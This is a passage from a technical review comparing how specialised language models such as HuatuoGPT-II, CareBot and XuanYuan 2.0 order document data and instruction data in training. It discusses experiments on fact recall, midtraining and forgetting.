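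The HuatuoGPT-II paper also compares training losses. In the two-stage model, the loss fluctuated widely during continued pre-training, which the paper attributes to the corpus's mixed styles and languages, and was at a very different level during fine-tuning. This comparison is weak evidence for the paper's method. Text that one language model has rewritten in a uniform style is easier to predict, so its loss will be steadier whether or not the model being trained retains more medical knowledge.

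The one-stage model differs from the two-stage model in two ways at once, because its documents are rewritten and its stages are merged. A further test pulls these apart by adding a one-stage model trained on documents that had not been rewritten. The scores are on CMExam, a large set of Chinese medical exam questions:

| Training | CMExam score |
|---|---|
| Two stages, documents as plain text | 50.5 |
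| One stage, documents as plain text | 49.3 |
| One stage, documents rewritten as questions and answers | 53.4 |

Merging the stages without rewriting lowered the score by 1.2 points, which is about as much as chance can produce between such runs. Rewriting the documents then raised it by 4.1 points. On this evidence, the gain on exam questions comes mostly from the change of format, and the new order contributes little or nothing by itself. These runs were much smaller than the one for the finished model, which was trained in the same way on the full data and scored 65.8, so the relative effects of format and order could be different at full scale.

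Order might still help once the documents have been rewritten. Testing this would require a fourth model, trained on the rewritten documents first and on the instruction data in a separate second stage. If it scored about 53, the one-stage schedule would have added nothing. If it scored about 50, rewriting and merging would be useful only in combination. The second result is possible because mixing plain documents with answers keeps changing which tokens count towards the loss, and rewriting removes that problem.

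Exam scores may also miss part of the effect. One-stage adaptation had its clearest advantage in conversation, where rewriting gives the model millions of extra examples of a question followed by a full answer. This, too, is an effect of format. GPT-4 judged most of these comparisons, and it had also written the answers in the instruction data.

### The puzzle in the *β* test

The developers' most direct test of order varied *β* while keeping the data and the ranking fixed. Performance was best near *β* = 2, the value they used for the finished model. A moderate overlap therefore seems to work better than a strict sequence or a very loose blend, at least in these small runs.

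But the paper's scale for *β* does not fit its formula. The paper describes *β* = 0 as mixed sampling, meaning a uniform shuffle of all sources. With priorities of *β*^*K*, the uniform shuffle is at *β* = 1, where every priority equals one. At *β* = 0, every source with a positive *K* has a priority of zero, so the sampler could never draw from it while any source with a positive priority remained. If every *K* is positive, the formula divides zero by zero.

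The simplest explanation is that "0" was just a label for the run with no priorities. In that case the test included a plain shuffle, and *β* = 2 means that each level has twice the priority of the one below. Alternatively, the developers' software may have calculated priorities differently, for example as *e*^(*βK*), where *e* is about 2.718. That formula gives a uniform shuffle at *β* = 0. At the best setting, *β* = 2, each level would then have 7.4 times the priority of the one below, which makes the sequence much stricter. When 90 per cent of one source had been used, the model would have been trained on only 27 per cent of the next, compared with 68 per cent under the published formula.

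Apollo offers a small clue, since several people worked on both projects and its priorities of 16 and 2 are powers of two, as the published formula would give with *β* = 2. Anyone copying the method should still check the pre-processing script before relying on the number, because the two readings produce noticeably different streams.

### How often to read each kind of data

HuatuoGPT-II trains on its documents three times and its instruction data once, while Apollo trains on its documents once and its instruction data twice. Both teams list these numbers among their training settings without justifying them. The resulting mixtures are very different. In HuatuoGPT-II, the 142,000 instruction items make up less than 1 per cent of about 15.9 million training examples, counting repeats, before the ShareGPT conversations are added. In Apollo, instruction data is 32 per cent of the tokens.

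The same sampling rule therefore has a different effect in each model. Suppose an average HuatuoGPT-II item has 500 tokens. At half a million tokens per update, the run would take about 15,000 updates, and the instruction items would fill about 135 of them. The gradual shift in HuatuoGPT-II is thus mainly between kinds of document, with a short phase of instruction data at the end. That short phase may be enough, since the documents already look like questions and answers.

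Three passes over the documents is also consistent with the small-scale repetition experiments, in which loss on medical text was lowest after 3 to 4 passes. This is only rough support, because those experiments repeated raw text in models trained from scratch. Priority sampling would also let a developer repeat some documents more than others, because the number of copies and the priority are set separately.

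### XuanYuan 2.0: one pool, fully shuffled

Priority sampling is one of several ways to merge the stages. *XuanYuan 2.0* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2023) describes the simplest, called hybrid-tuning, which randomly shuffles general documents, financial documents, general instructions and financial instructions into a single training set. Du Xiaoman Financial used it to build a Chinese financial model on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

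XuanYuan 2.0 shuffles its data to prevent catastrophic forgetting, so the model replays general text and general instructions until the last step. HuatuoGPT-II and Apollo use no general documents. They rely on general instruction data to preserve the model's wider abilities, and priority sampling leaves most of that data until late in the run. The drawback of XuanYuan 2.0's shuffle is that the model never has a final period of mostly instruction data in which to adapt to answering questions.

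It is unknown whether this is a good trade. Zhang and colleagues used human graders to compare their model with other open Chinese chat models, and describe it as having a robust knowledge base and good conversational ability. They report no comparison of the shuffle with a two-stage run or any other order. They also do not give the proportions of the four kinds of data, so nobody could repeat the recipe. Their list of training settings has separate groups for pre-training and fine-tuning, which is odd for a one-stage method, and probably describes how BLOOM itself was trained.

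### CareBot: a bridge between two stages

Zhao and colleagues kept separate stages for CareBot, a Chinese and English medical model built on LLaMA3-8B, but split continued pre-training into two phases to make each change of data smaller. The first phase, called Stable, uses 95 per cent medical text and 5 per cent general text. The second, called Boost, uses half medical text of especially high quality and half medical instruction data. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction data follows. The share of instruction data therefore rises in two steps, from zero to 50 per cent and then to 100 per cent, whereas Apollo's rises along a curve.

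| Model | Documents | Instruction data | How the two come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-II | Medical, rewritten, read three times | Read once | One pool with priorities at several levels |
| Apollo | Medical, rewritten, read once | Read twice | One pool with priorities of 16 and 2 |
| XuanYuan 2.0 | General and financial, plain text | General and financial | One pool, shuffled |
| CareBot | Mostly medical, plain text | Half of the Boost phase, then alone | Separate phases with a mixed phase between them |

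To test the Boost phase, Zhao and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy on medical tests during training. In the Stable phase, accuracy rose at first with large fluctuations, but after 45 billion tokens it settled at around the base model's level, so a large amount of medical text had improved it little. Another 20 billion tokens of the same mixture made hardly any difference, whereas switching to the Boost mixture instead improved accuracy clearly and consistently.

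They interpret this as support for a smooth transition. However, the Boost phase adds instruction data, uses better documents and raises the share of Chinese tokens from 10 to 40 per cent, all at once. Scores improved on the three Chinese tests but fell slightly on the four English ones, so the additional Chinese text could account for much of the gain without any help from the instruction data. Another possible cause is familiarity with the questions. CareBot's fine-tuning set draws partly on CMB and MedQA, two collections of exam questions that also supply two of the seven tests. If the Boost phase used similar material, the model would have had practice with the format. A run with the Boost phase's language mix and documents but no instruction data would show how much of the improvement comes from the instruction data.

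Comparing CareBot with HuatuoGPT-II does not show which schedule is better either. CareBot-Chat scored 63.7 on the English MedQA questions, against 41.1 for the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-II, but HuatuoGPT-II was ahead on two of the three Chinese tests, including CMB (60.4 to 52.5). These differences match the strengths of the base models, since CareBot builds on LLaMA3-8B, which is strong in English, and HuatuoGPT-II on Baichuan2, which is strong in Chinese.

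CareBot did better than HuatuoGPT-II in longer conversations, and its lead grew with each turn as HuatuoGPT-II's answers became less relevant and less complete. Zhao and colleagues credit their selection of multi-turn dialogues for fine-tuning. This is plausible, because HuatuoGPT-II's medical data contained only single exchanges, and a better schedule could not have made up for the missing multi-turn examples.

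### Letting the model's loss set the pace

All four schedules are fixed before training starts, so if the model has learned everything it can from the encyclopedias halfway through the run, priority sampling keeps drawing from them at the planned rate. *Citrus* (2025) describes an alternative that adjusts the proportions of the sources as training proceeds, for the continued pre-training of a medical model.

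The method treats the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must balance trying new slot machines with unknown payouts against playing the best one so far. Each source is a machine, and its payout is the model's training loss on text from that source. The assumption in Citrus is that a model gains little from rereading material it already knows, so the program should draw more from sources on which the loss is still high.

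This would correct one weakness of fixed priorities, but it assumes that a high loss means there is something left to learn. Loss can also be high because a source is full of typing errors, random strings or advertising in many styles, and the bandit would then keep sampling the worst text in the collection. LARE, the rule that sets loss multipliers during training, does the opposite and gives more weight to the sources with the lowest loss. Given a source of messy patient records and a source of clean textbooks, the Citrus method would tend to favour the records and LARE the textbooks.

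## Whether documents or instruction data should come first

HuatuoGPT-II, Apollo and CareBot all finish training mostly on instruction data. Chen, Wang and colleagues justify this order for HuatuoGPT-II by comparing the model to a student, who should read the textbook before trying the exercises. They also want training to end on data that resembles real use, such as their patient questions.

This reasoning fits the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Chen, Wang and colleagues cite. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, and instruction data mainly teaches it the style of a good reply. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models, still gives this difference as the reason to run a document stage before an instruction stage.

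Experiments since 2023 have found that a little training on questions is often not enough for a model to answer questions about a document, even when it has learned the document thoroughly.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program generated a six-sentence biography of each person and six questions with short answers, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" The biographies stood in for documents and the questions for instruction data.

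Small models, most with 124 million parameters, were trained from scratch on everybody's biography but on questions about only half of the people. They were then tested on questions about the other half. The models had never read a question about these people, so they had to answer using what they had learned from the biographies.

| Training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| Biographies and questions mixed throughout | 86.6% |
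| One biography per person, then questions | 9.7% |
| Five differently worded biographies, then questions | 41% |
| One biography in five shuffled sentence orders, then questions | 70% |
| Five differently worded and shuffled biographies, then questions | 96.6% |

The model that scored 9.7 per cent had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, and fine-tuning had taught it to answer the practice questions. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, and poorly on everything else. Models with 682 million parameters did no better after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Fine-tuning that left the original parameters unchanged improved the scores only slightly, so forgetting was not the main cause.

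To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained model and tested how early in a biography they could read each fact from its internal state. When the model had seen only one biography per person, they could read the employer with only about 2 per cent accuracy until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had in effect learned that somebody with this birthday, from this city, with this degree, works at Meta, but a question gives only the person's name. After training on varied biographies, they could read all six facts from the state right after the person's name.

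The highest score in the table belongs to a documents-first run, although the experiment is often taken as a case against putting documents first. Training failed when each fact appeared in a single fixed form and question training came afterwards. Medical corpora state common facts, such as warfarin's bleeding risk, in many ways, so putting documents first is probably safe for these. It is much riskier for a dose in a new guideline or a finding in a single case report. Varied wording elsewhere in the corpus may help, since giving some people several differently worded biographies also improved the answers about people who had only one.

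In the mixed run, the model first learned the answers to the practice questions, then linked them to the matching biographies, and only much later began to answer questions about the other half of the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. Questions made up 80 per cent of the items in that run, far more than in real training mixtures, and a higher share worked better.

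These models had read only invented biographies, but the problem also occurs in models that have had ordinary pre-training. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three pretrained models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about 5,000 of them. Models trained on the biographies and questions shuffled together scored over 38 points higher on questions about the other 5,000 people than models trained on the biographies first. The figures are averages over three runs, and models trained in either order had learned both the biographies and the practice questions.

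They explain the gap by comparing the model's internal state for a fact when it reads the biography with its state for the same fact when it reads the question. The model can retrieve the fact when the two states are similar enough. For one attribute in the Llama model, they were similar enough for 76 per cent of people after mixed training, against 20 per cent after training in stages. Mixed training pulls the two states together because the same parameters have to lower the loss on biographies and questions at once, whereas training in stages leads the model to a separate solution for each. However, each person had one biography with a fixed sentence order, and the documents-first model of 2023 scored only 9.7 per cent with data of that kind.

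### Practising on questions before the documents arrive

Because the mixed runs combined documents and questions, they could not show whether the questions helped because they came early or only because they were included. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tried to separate these effects with a method they call pre-instruction-tuning. They argue that documents are dense and questions are simple. An article on the film *Oppenheimer* may mention in passing that Jennifer Lame edited it, without repeating the film's name. A model that already knows people ask who edited a film should store that sentence in a more useful way.

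They used the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, which Llama-2 had mostly not seen, and had a language model write roughly five questions per article. They used 1,720 film articles with practice questions, and 256 other film articles for the test. Except in the two reference rows, every model in the table was trained on the text of the 256 test articles, but none was trained on questions about them. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

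| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions (the usual order) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Everything mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| Practice questions, then their articles, then test articles | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Practice questions together with their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
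| No further training, but with the article in front of the model | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The usual order scores about 15 points below the best schedule in the table at both model sizes. A further variant, which trains on the practice questions alone before combining them with their articles, raised the smaller model's score to 48.1. But training on practice questions alone before the test articles added only 1 point for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. Most of the gain appeared when the model trained on questions alongside the articles that answer them. When the articles followed in a separate phase, accuracy on the practice questions fell from almost perfect to 30 per cent.

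Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Mixing the test articles into the question stage of the usual order left the score at 30.2, so the result isn't explained by that stage erasing the articles. Giving more weight in the loss to the important words did not help either, so questions do more than point to those words. Training first on the 1,720 practice articles without any questions gave 26.9, slightly worse than leaving them out.

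The most direct test of order used the same material throughout, showed each item three times, and changed only whether each question came before or after its own article. When all three readings of a question came before all three readings of its article, the final score was 38.2. The reverse order scored 27.2, no better than training on the test articles alone. When the model cycled through all the material three times, the scores were closer, at 45.9 with questions first and 43.2 with articles first. This is probably because the model has seen every question by the second cycle in either order. A team that cannot control the order precisely could interleave questions and articles and lose only a few points.

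The method also worked across subjects. Llama-2 7B scored 36.9 on the film questions after training on articles and questions from other fields, against 23.6 for the usual order. On biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset, it answered 58.1 per cent correctly with earlier training on Wikipedia and 29.6 per cent without. Even the lower score is well above the 9.7 reported in 2023, though the comparison is rough. Jiang, Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the earlier failures to the questions and answers already present in Llama-2's pre-training data.

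These 2024 results cover one family of models and short facts, and the researchers leave reasoning and comprehension to future work. The best-performing schedule ends on plain documents, after which the models tended to lose the question-and-answer format, so the researchers mixed 64 question pairs into the document training to preserve it. A medical assistant would need much more than that. The experiments do not include conversational fine-tuning after the test articles, so it is unknown whether the 15-point advantage would remain afterwards.

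### Instruction data inside document training

Other groups avoided the choice by putting instruction data into the document stage. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter open model to write tasks with answers from any text. They appended the tasks, about five per text, to the text and trained on the result as on any other document, computing the loss on every token.

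In pre-training from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with a fifth of the texts treated in this way, the average over nine tests rose from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model of 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 for one of 1.3 billion. The 500-million model also improved faster in later instruction tuning. These gains are modest. The specialised results look better. All the further-trained models here are versions of Llama3-8B, and the two document methods used the same number of tokens:

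| Training | Biomedicine, average of five tests | Finance, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no further training | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instruction data only | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| Plain documents and general instruction data | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| Documents with tasks attached and general instruction data | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Adding plain biomedical abstracts or financial news to the general instruction data brought no improvement. Of the 7.7 points gained in biomedicine, 5 required no biomedical documents, so much of the benefit is practice at doing tasks. Attaching tasks to the documents added about 2.7 points in biomedicine and 1.4 in finance. But both kinds of document training lowered scores on US medical licensing questions, the test closest to a doctor's knowledge. The original model scored 40.6, compared with 35.5 after training on plain documents and 38.0 after training on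 documents with tasks. One reason may be that each task sits directly below the text that answers it, so the model practises reading more than remembering.

Cheng and colleagues needed a model to write 200 million pairs for their pre-training runs from scratch. In *Mix-CPT*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by mixing specialised documents with existing general instruction data unrelated to them. They removed all conversation markers so that the instruction items looked like ordinary text, and added a loss term to limit forgetting by keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's. They then briefly fine-tuned the model on 10,000 of the easiest instruction items and 5,000 preference pairs from the same data.

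With Llama-3-8B as the base, the evidence that the instruction data helped the model absorb documents is mixed. Before fine-tuning, and without the extra loss term, adding instruction data raised the score in the target field by 1.7 points for Wikipedia knowledge and 2.3 for code, compared with documents alone. It made almost no difference for mathematics, where the scores were 37.73 and 37.72.

After fine-tuning, the Wikipedia model scored 44.1 on factual questions, against 22.2 for the usual sequence of documents, instruction data and preference training. The version adapted to mathematics scored 44.4 on the same questions without any extra Wikipedia text, so the gain cannot come from better absorption of the Wikipedia documents. A more likely cause is that the short fine-tuning stage did less damage to the model's tendency to give brief answers, which exact-match scoring favours. In mathematics,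 the usual sequence scored slightly higher, at 37.4 against 36.0.

More recent work suggests that questions help partly because they restate the facts. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, collected 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after their models' training data ended. A language model rewrote each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The researchers continued pre-training on the originals, paraphrases of them or the rewritten versions, using the same number of tokens each time and filling the rest of each batch with general text.

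A 7-billion-parameter model resumed its original pre-training on either repeated original text or only rewritten versions of it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts rose from 34.3 per cent to 37.2 with the original text and 42.3 with the rewritten versions. On questions that required inference from the text, it rose from 41.3 per cent to 42.1 and 50.9 respectively. The rewritten versions contained the tested phrases less often than the originals, so leaked answers do not explain the gain. They were worse than the originals at teaching the model to complete factual sentences from the source, but keeping some of the original text in the mix fixed this.

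Rewriting the text as questions and answers worked about as well as rewriting it as textbook chapters or blog posts. For a model that has already seen many questions in pre-training, having a second account of the same facts probably matters more than the format of that account. A model with 1 billion parameters gained little from the rewritten versions, and the advantage grew from 7 billion parameters upwards.

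### Starting from a model that already follows instructions

Many teams now adapt a model that its maker has already trained on instruction data, and this puts instructions first before the team has made any choice. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, compared this starting point with others while building a statistics model from LLaMA-3.2-3B. One pipeline began with the base model and trained it on statistical documents, then on statistical questions and answers. Another inserted 115,000 general instruction items between the two. The third began with Meta's instruction-tuned version and went straight to the statistical questions. Each ended with preference training, which lowered the word-problem scores in the two pipelines built on the base model. These are the scores before that last step:

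| Training | Statistics exam | School word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.1 | 29.9 |
| + documents + statistical questions | 26.1 | 33.9 |
| + documents + general instructions + statistical questions | 25.8 | 36.5 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| + statistical questions (version best on the exam) | 41.5 | 53.6 |

Zeng and Huang conclude that specialised documents are of little use to a model that cannot yet follow instructions. Their data cannot support this as a finding about order, because the instruction-first pipeline had no document stage. Meta's instruction training was also far more extensive than anything the other pipelines received. The document stage had only about 7,500 paper excerpts and 1,200 definitions.

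The exam may also have been unable to measure any knowledge gained from the documents. The base model and the six models trained from it all answered between 74 and 76 of the 287 questions correctly, which is hard to explain if they were working out the answers. They may have been choosing by habit, for instance by favouring one letter. The experiment does show that a team with so little data is much better off starting from Meta's instruction-tuned model. Even then, the largest gain on the exam was only 11 questions, and it came with a drop of almost 11 points on word problems.

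Training an instruction-tuned model on documents can weaken its ability to follow instructions. After document training, the medical models in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) improved by an average of 6.6 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 1.6 per cent at 24 billion, but lost some of that ability. Merging, which combines the parameters of two models, restored part of it and slightly raised the scores. The clinical study *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) includes merging in its pipeline, combining the document-trained model with the original instruction-tuned one.

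Other teams try to prevent the damage. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tests training an adapter on documents, in this case oil-well drilling reports, while it is attached to the base model, then moving it to the instruction-tuned model. This relies on the two models having very similar parameters. In *IKnow* (2025), a program instead turns the documents into requests and answers, for example by hiding a phrase and asking for it. HuatuoGPT-II's rewriting has the same purpose but needs a language model.

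### How far the two views conflict

The textbook argument is about which data should shape a model last, and pre-instruction-tuning is about what a model should learn before it trains on new documents, so a team could follow both. It would train the model on questions together with their articles, then on the new documents, and finally on conversational data. None of the experiments above tests that full sequence.

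HuatuoGPT-II is also a poor example of putting documents first, because its documents were in question-and-answer form, so the model trained on exercises from the first batch. Its rewriting test, in which the gain came from that format, fits the biography experiments better than it fits the textbook analogy.

Those experiments also suggest an improvement to HuatuoGPT-II, which was trained on each rewritten pair three times in identical form. Training once on each of three different rewritings of the same fragment would use about as many tokens and add the variety that helped in both 2023 and 2026. The extra work would be in generating the text. Judging by the 1-billion-parameter result, very small models would probably benefit less.

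The views do disagree about where to put the separate instruction data, HuatuoGPT-II's 142,000 patient questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues place these last, and their test of *β* covered only the range from a full mixture to strictly documents first. If the rewritten documents have priorities from 16 down to 2, giving the patient questions a priority of 32 instead of 1 would move most of them to the front without reordering the rest. The rewritten documents would continue to train the model to answer questions, so the loss of format that concerned Jiang, Sun and colleagues should be small.

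## Introducing specialised text before, during or after general text

HuatuoGPT-II, Apollo and CareBot were built on base models already trained on general text, but a developer who trains a model from scratch has to choose an order. The specialised text can come before, alongside or after the general text, and experiments from 2026 cover all three placements. Few of them use medical or legal text. Most use mathematics, code, chemistry, foreign languages or music written as symbols, and they measure loss far more often than correct answers.

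### Specialised text first

A model that reads all its specialised text first can forget most of it, as the loss-multiplier experiment showed for mathematics. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the opposite risk, which they call primacy bias, where early specialised text makes a model worse at learning the general text that follows.

Harwani and Zheng first studied the effect of training order in small image classifiers. They trained each network for 30,000 updates on pictures with random labels, which it memorised, then for 120,000 updates on mostly correct labels. The smaller networks ended up less accurate than identical networks trained on correct labels from the start, but the first phase made almost no difference to the larger ones. When the researchers ranked the units in each network by how active they were, they found that the smaller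 networks relied on many of the same units in both phases, while the larger ones had enough spare units to learn the second task with different ones.

They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model trained on either English or one of four other sources: program code, mathematical web pages, German Wikipedia or Finnish Wikipedia. In the second half, every model trained on three batches of English for each batch of the other source. At all three sizes, the models that started with another source finished with a higher loss on unseen English than those that started with English.

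This comparison changes the amount of English as well as the order. English made up 87.5 per cent of all batches for the English-first models and 37.5 per cent for the others, so the English-first models read more than twice as much of the text that the test measured. Harwani and Zheng say that each half was largely long enough for the models to converge, in which case the extra English would matter little. But the runs were very short. The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, read about 1.4 billion bytes of text, perhaps 350 million ordinary tokens, whereas a normal run supplies tens of tokens per parameter. More English would probably have helped it at any point in training. The training data also grew with the model, so the language experiments cannot show that larger models escape the problem, as the title suggests. The evidence for that claim comes from the image classifiers.

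Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, works as follows:

1. The developer picks a fixed sample of the text that the model will read later. Harwani and Zheng used 10 per cent of the English corpus.
2. At each step, with a probability of 30 per cent, the training program replaces the scheduled batch with one from this sample.
3. This continues until the end of the run. The sample also stays in the ordinary pool, so the model reads no extra text and takes no extra steps.

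With 1 billion parameters, the method lowered the final English loss with each of the four other sources. It also lowered the average loss over English and the other source. Part of the improvement must come from the mixture, because the replacements raise the share of English from 37.5 to about 56 per cent of the batches. The average also favours a run trained on nearly equal amounts of both kinds of text, because it weights them equally. A shuffled run with 56 per cent English would show how much the early timing adds.

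The reverse order, with English first and the specialised source second, is closer to what developers of specialised models do. Here Exposure Therapy means giving the model a small sample of specialised text from the beginning, and it generally lowered the loss on the specialised source. In the version closest to ordinary continued pre-training, the second half contained no English. The early sample then made little difference to the loss on code and mathematics, but it still helped with German and Finnish, which share less with English. The early sample also lowered the average loss in all four cases, apparently because the models forgot less English. Harwani and Zheng tested this version only on models with 100 million parameters.

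### A mixed phase before fine-tuning

There is therefore little reason to put the specialised text first, and even the remedy for its problems is a form of mixing. In their midtraining study, Liu, Neubig and Xiong start with general text and add the specialised source partway through the run. They give a mathematical reason why this should reduce forgetting during the fine-tuning that follows.

Let *J*ₚ be the loss on general text and *J*ₜ the loss on the fine-tuning data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇*J*, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. The argument has four steps:

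1. Each fine-tuning step moves the parameters against ∇*J*ₜ by an amount that the learning rate *η* sets.
2. If the slope of the general-text loss cannot change faster than some constant *L*ₚ, one step raises that loss by at most −*η*⟨∇*J*ₚ, ∇*J*ₜ⟩ + ½*L*ₚ*η*²‖∇*J*ₜ‖². The angle brackets are positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict.
3. Adding this up over all the steps gives a limit on the total rise.
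4. When *η* is small enough, each step also lowers the fine-tuning loss by at least ½*η*‖∇*J*ₜ‖². The squared gradients therefore cannot add up to more than 2 ÷ *η* times the distance that the fine-tuning loss has left to fall.

The result is the bound on forgetting:

rise in general-text loss ≤ −*η* × (sum of ⟨∇*J*ₚ, ∇*J*ₜ⟩ over all steps) + *ηL*ₚ × (*J*ₜ at the start − lowest possible *J*ₜ)

The first term measures whether training steps that improve the model on medical questions also improve it on web text. If they do, the term is negative and the limit falls, but if they make the model worse on web text, the limit rises. The second term measures how far the loss at the start of fine-tuning is above the lowest loss the model could reach. Suppose a model starts fine-tuning with a loss of 3.0 on medical questions and could reach 1.5 at best. Midtraining that lowers the starting loss to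 2.0 cuts the second term to a third.

The bound is an upper limit on forgetting, so lowering it does not guarantee less forgetting. It also applies to plain gradient descent, not AdamW, and Liu and colleagues call it a sketch whose assumptions need not hold throughout a real model. It covers only the rise in loss during fine-tuning, and a midtrained model, having given up some web text, may start from a higher loss. Developers care about the loss at the end, which the experiments measure directly.

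Every model was trained on 128 billion tokens. The control was trained only on web text, while the others also had a specialised source mixed in from some point onwards. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on small task datasets. The table gives the resulting loss on unseen Python code and school mathematics problems, averaged over five runs.

| Model size | Python, web text only | Python, 20% code mixed in | School mathematics, web text only | School mathematics, 12% mathematics mixed in |
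|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 2.656 | 2.504 | 1.384 | 1.339 |
| 160M | 2.314 | 2.134 | 1.163 | 1.114 |
| 410M | 2.151 | 1.971 | 1.043 | 1.004 |
| 1B | 2.174 | 1.888 | 0.942 | 0.851 |

The gain on Python at 1 billion parameters corresponds to about 25 per cent lower perplexity. The mathematics mixture also reduced forgetting in that model, whose loss on web text after fine-tuning was 3.018 instead of 3.134. With the code mixture, the difference was only 0.005.

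The data mixed in has to match the task. At 1 billion parameters, mixing in mathematics did not help with Python, and general instruction data had almost no effect on any task. On a set of school science questions, none of the five mixtures lowered the loss by more than 0.002. This is a little discouraging for medicine, although none of the mixtures contained science textbooks or papers. Liu and colleagues could predict much of the pattern by comparing how often each token occurs in two datasets. Gains were larger for mixtures that resembled the fine-tuning data more closely than web text did, with a correlation of 0.87 for the 70-million-parameter model and a weaker one for larger models. The comparison requires no training, so a team could run it on its own documents first.

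They also varied when they introduced the code, from about 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into the run, and its share of the data from then on, from 10 to 80 per cent. The best result came from an 80 per cent share that started early. When code started at 105 billion tokens, an 80 per cent share did substantially worse on code than a 10 per cent share, although it supplied eight times as much code. Raising the share did not make up for a later start. The loss was higher with 20 per cent from 63 billion tokens than with 10 per cent from 42 billion, and higher still with 30 per cent from 84 billion, even though the two later runs contained more code than the first.

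Liu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that a model becomes less able to change as training goes on. A simpler explanation for part of it is the learning rate, which fell along a cosine curve throughout the run. At 105 billion tokens it was about a tenth of its peak, so a model could not have learned late code quickly however plastic it was. This does not explain the odder finding that more late code was worse than less. These tests used only the 70- and 160-million-parameter models.

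The study also concludes that midtraining beats continued pre-training on specialised text alone. At 160 million parameters, the mixed run had a loss after fine-tuning of 2.134 on Python and 5.079 on web text, against 2.219 and 5.369 for the pure code run. But the mixed run introduced code at 12.6 billion tokens and the pure code run at 83 billion. The pure code run also trained on about twice as much code, at a lower learning rate. Since timing mattered so much elsewhere in the study, the late start could explain the whole difference. A fair comparison would use a run that switched to 20 per cent code at 83 billion tokens.

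### A small share from the very beginning

Researchers at a data-curation company took early mixing further with a method they call specialised pre-training. Developers mix the small dataset they would normally save for fine-tuning into the training data throughout pre-training, as a few per cent of the tokens, often repeating it up to 50 times. They then fine-tune on it as usual.

The main experiment trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which between 0.1 and 5 per cent came from a specialised source of about 300 million tokens. At 5 per cent, training passed over the source about 33 times. The comparison models were pre-trained only on general text. Both groups were then fine-tuned in the same way until their loss on unseen specialised text stopped falling.

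| Specialised source | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pre-training tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

On mathematical proofs, the smaller model overtook the larger one. The small reductions in loss correspond to large savings in compute, and accuracy on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics test rose by up to 6 points. The model also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, as the second term of the forgetting bound would predict for a model with less left to learn.

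The researchers attribute the gain to reduced overfitting. General text limits overfitting to the small source during pre-training, as in the repetition experiments, but it cannot do so when the model is fine-tuned on that source alone. On the music data, a model that had already been trained on 33 passes over the source overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on it before.

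The method fails when the source is too small. Even a 0.1 per cent share of 200 billion tokens means 67 passes over a source of 3 million tokens, and the benefit shrank or reversed in long runs with sources of 3 or 30 million tokens. For the 30-million-token source, it was better to train on 180 billion tokens of general text first, then continue for 20 billion more with a 1 per cent specialised share, or about seven passes. The best share also fell as runs grew longer, from 10 per cent in runs under 30 billion tokens to 2 per cent beyond 240 billion. The number of passes at the best share changed only from about 10 to 16, which agrees with the earlier finding that the number of passes determines when repetition starts to do harm.

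A company that sells data curation has an interest in showing that data placement matters, but the study's design is fair. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both kinds of model and reported cases where their method performed worse.

Academic work suggests the same conclusion, though it is not wholly independent because one researcher contributed to both projects. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone else fine-tunes a finished model again. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a medical model on its own referral letters, and the model might lose some of its medical knowledge. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: general pre-training, training on a target source, and fine-tuning on unrelated data.

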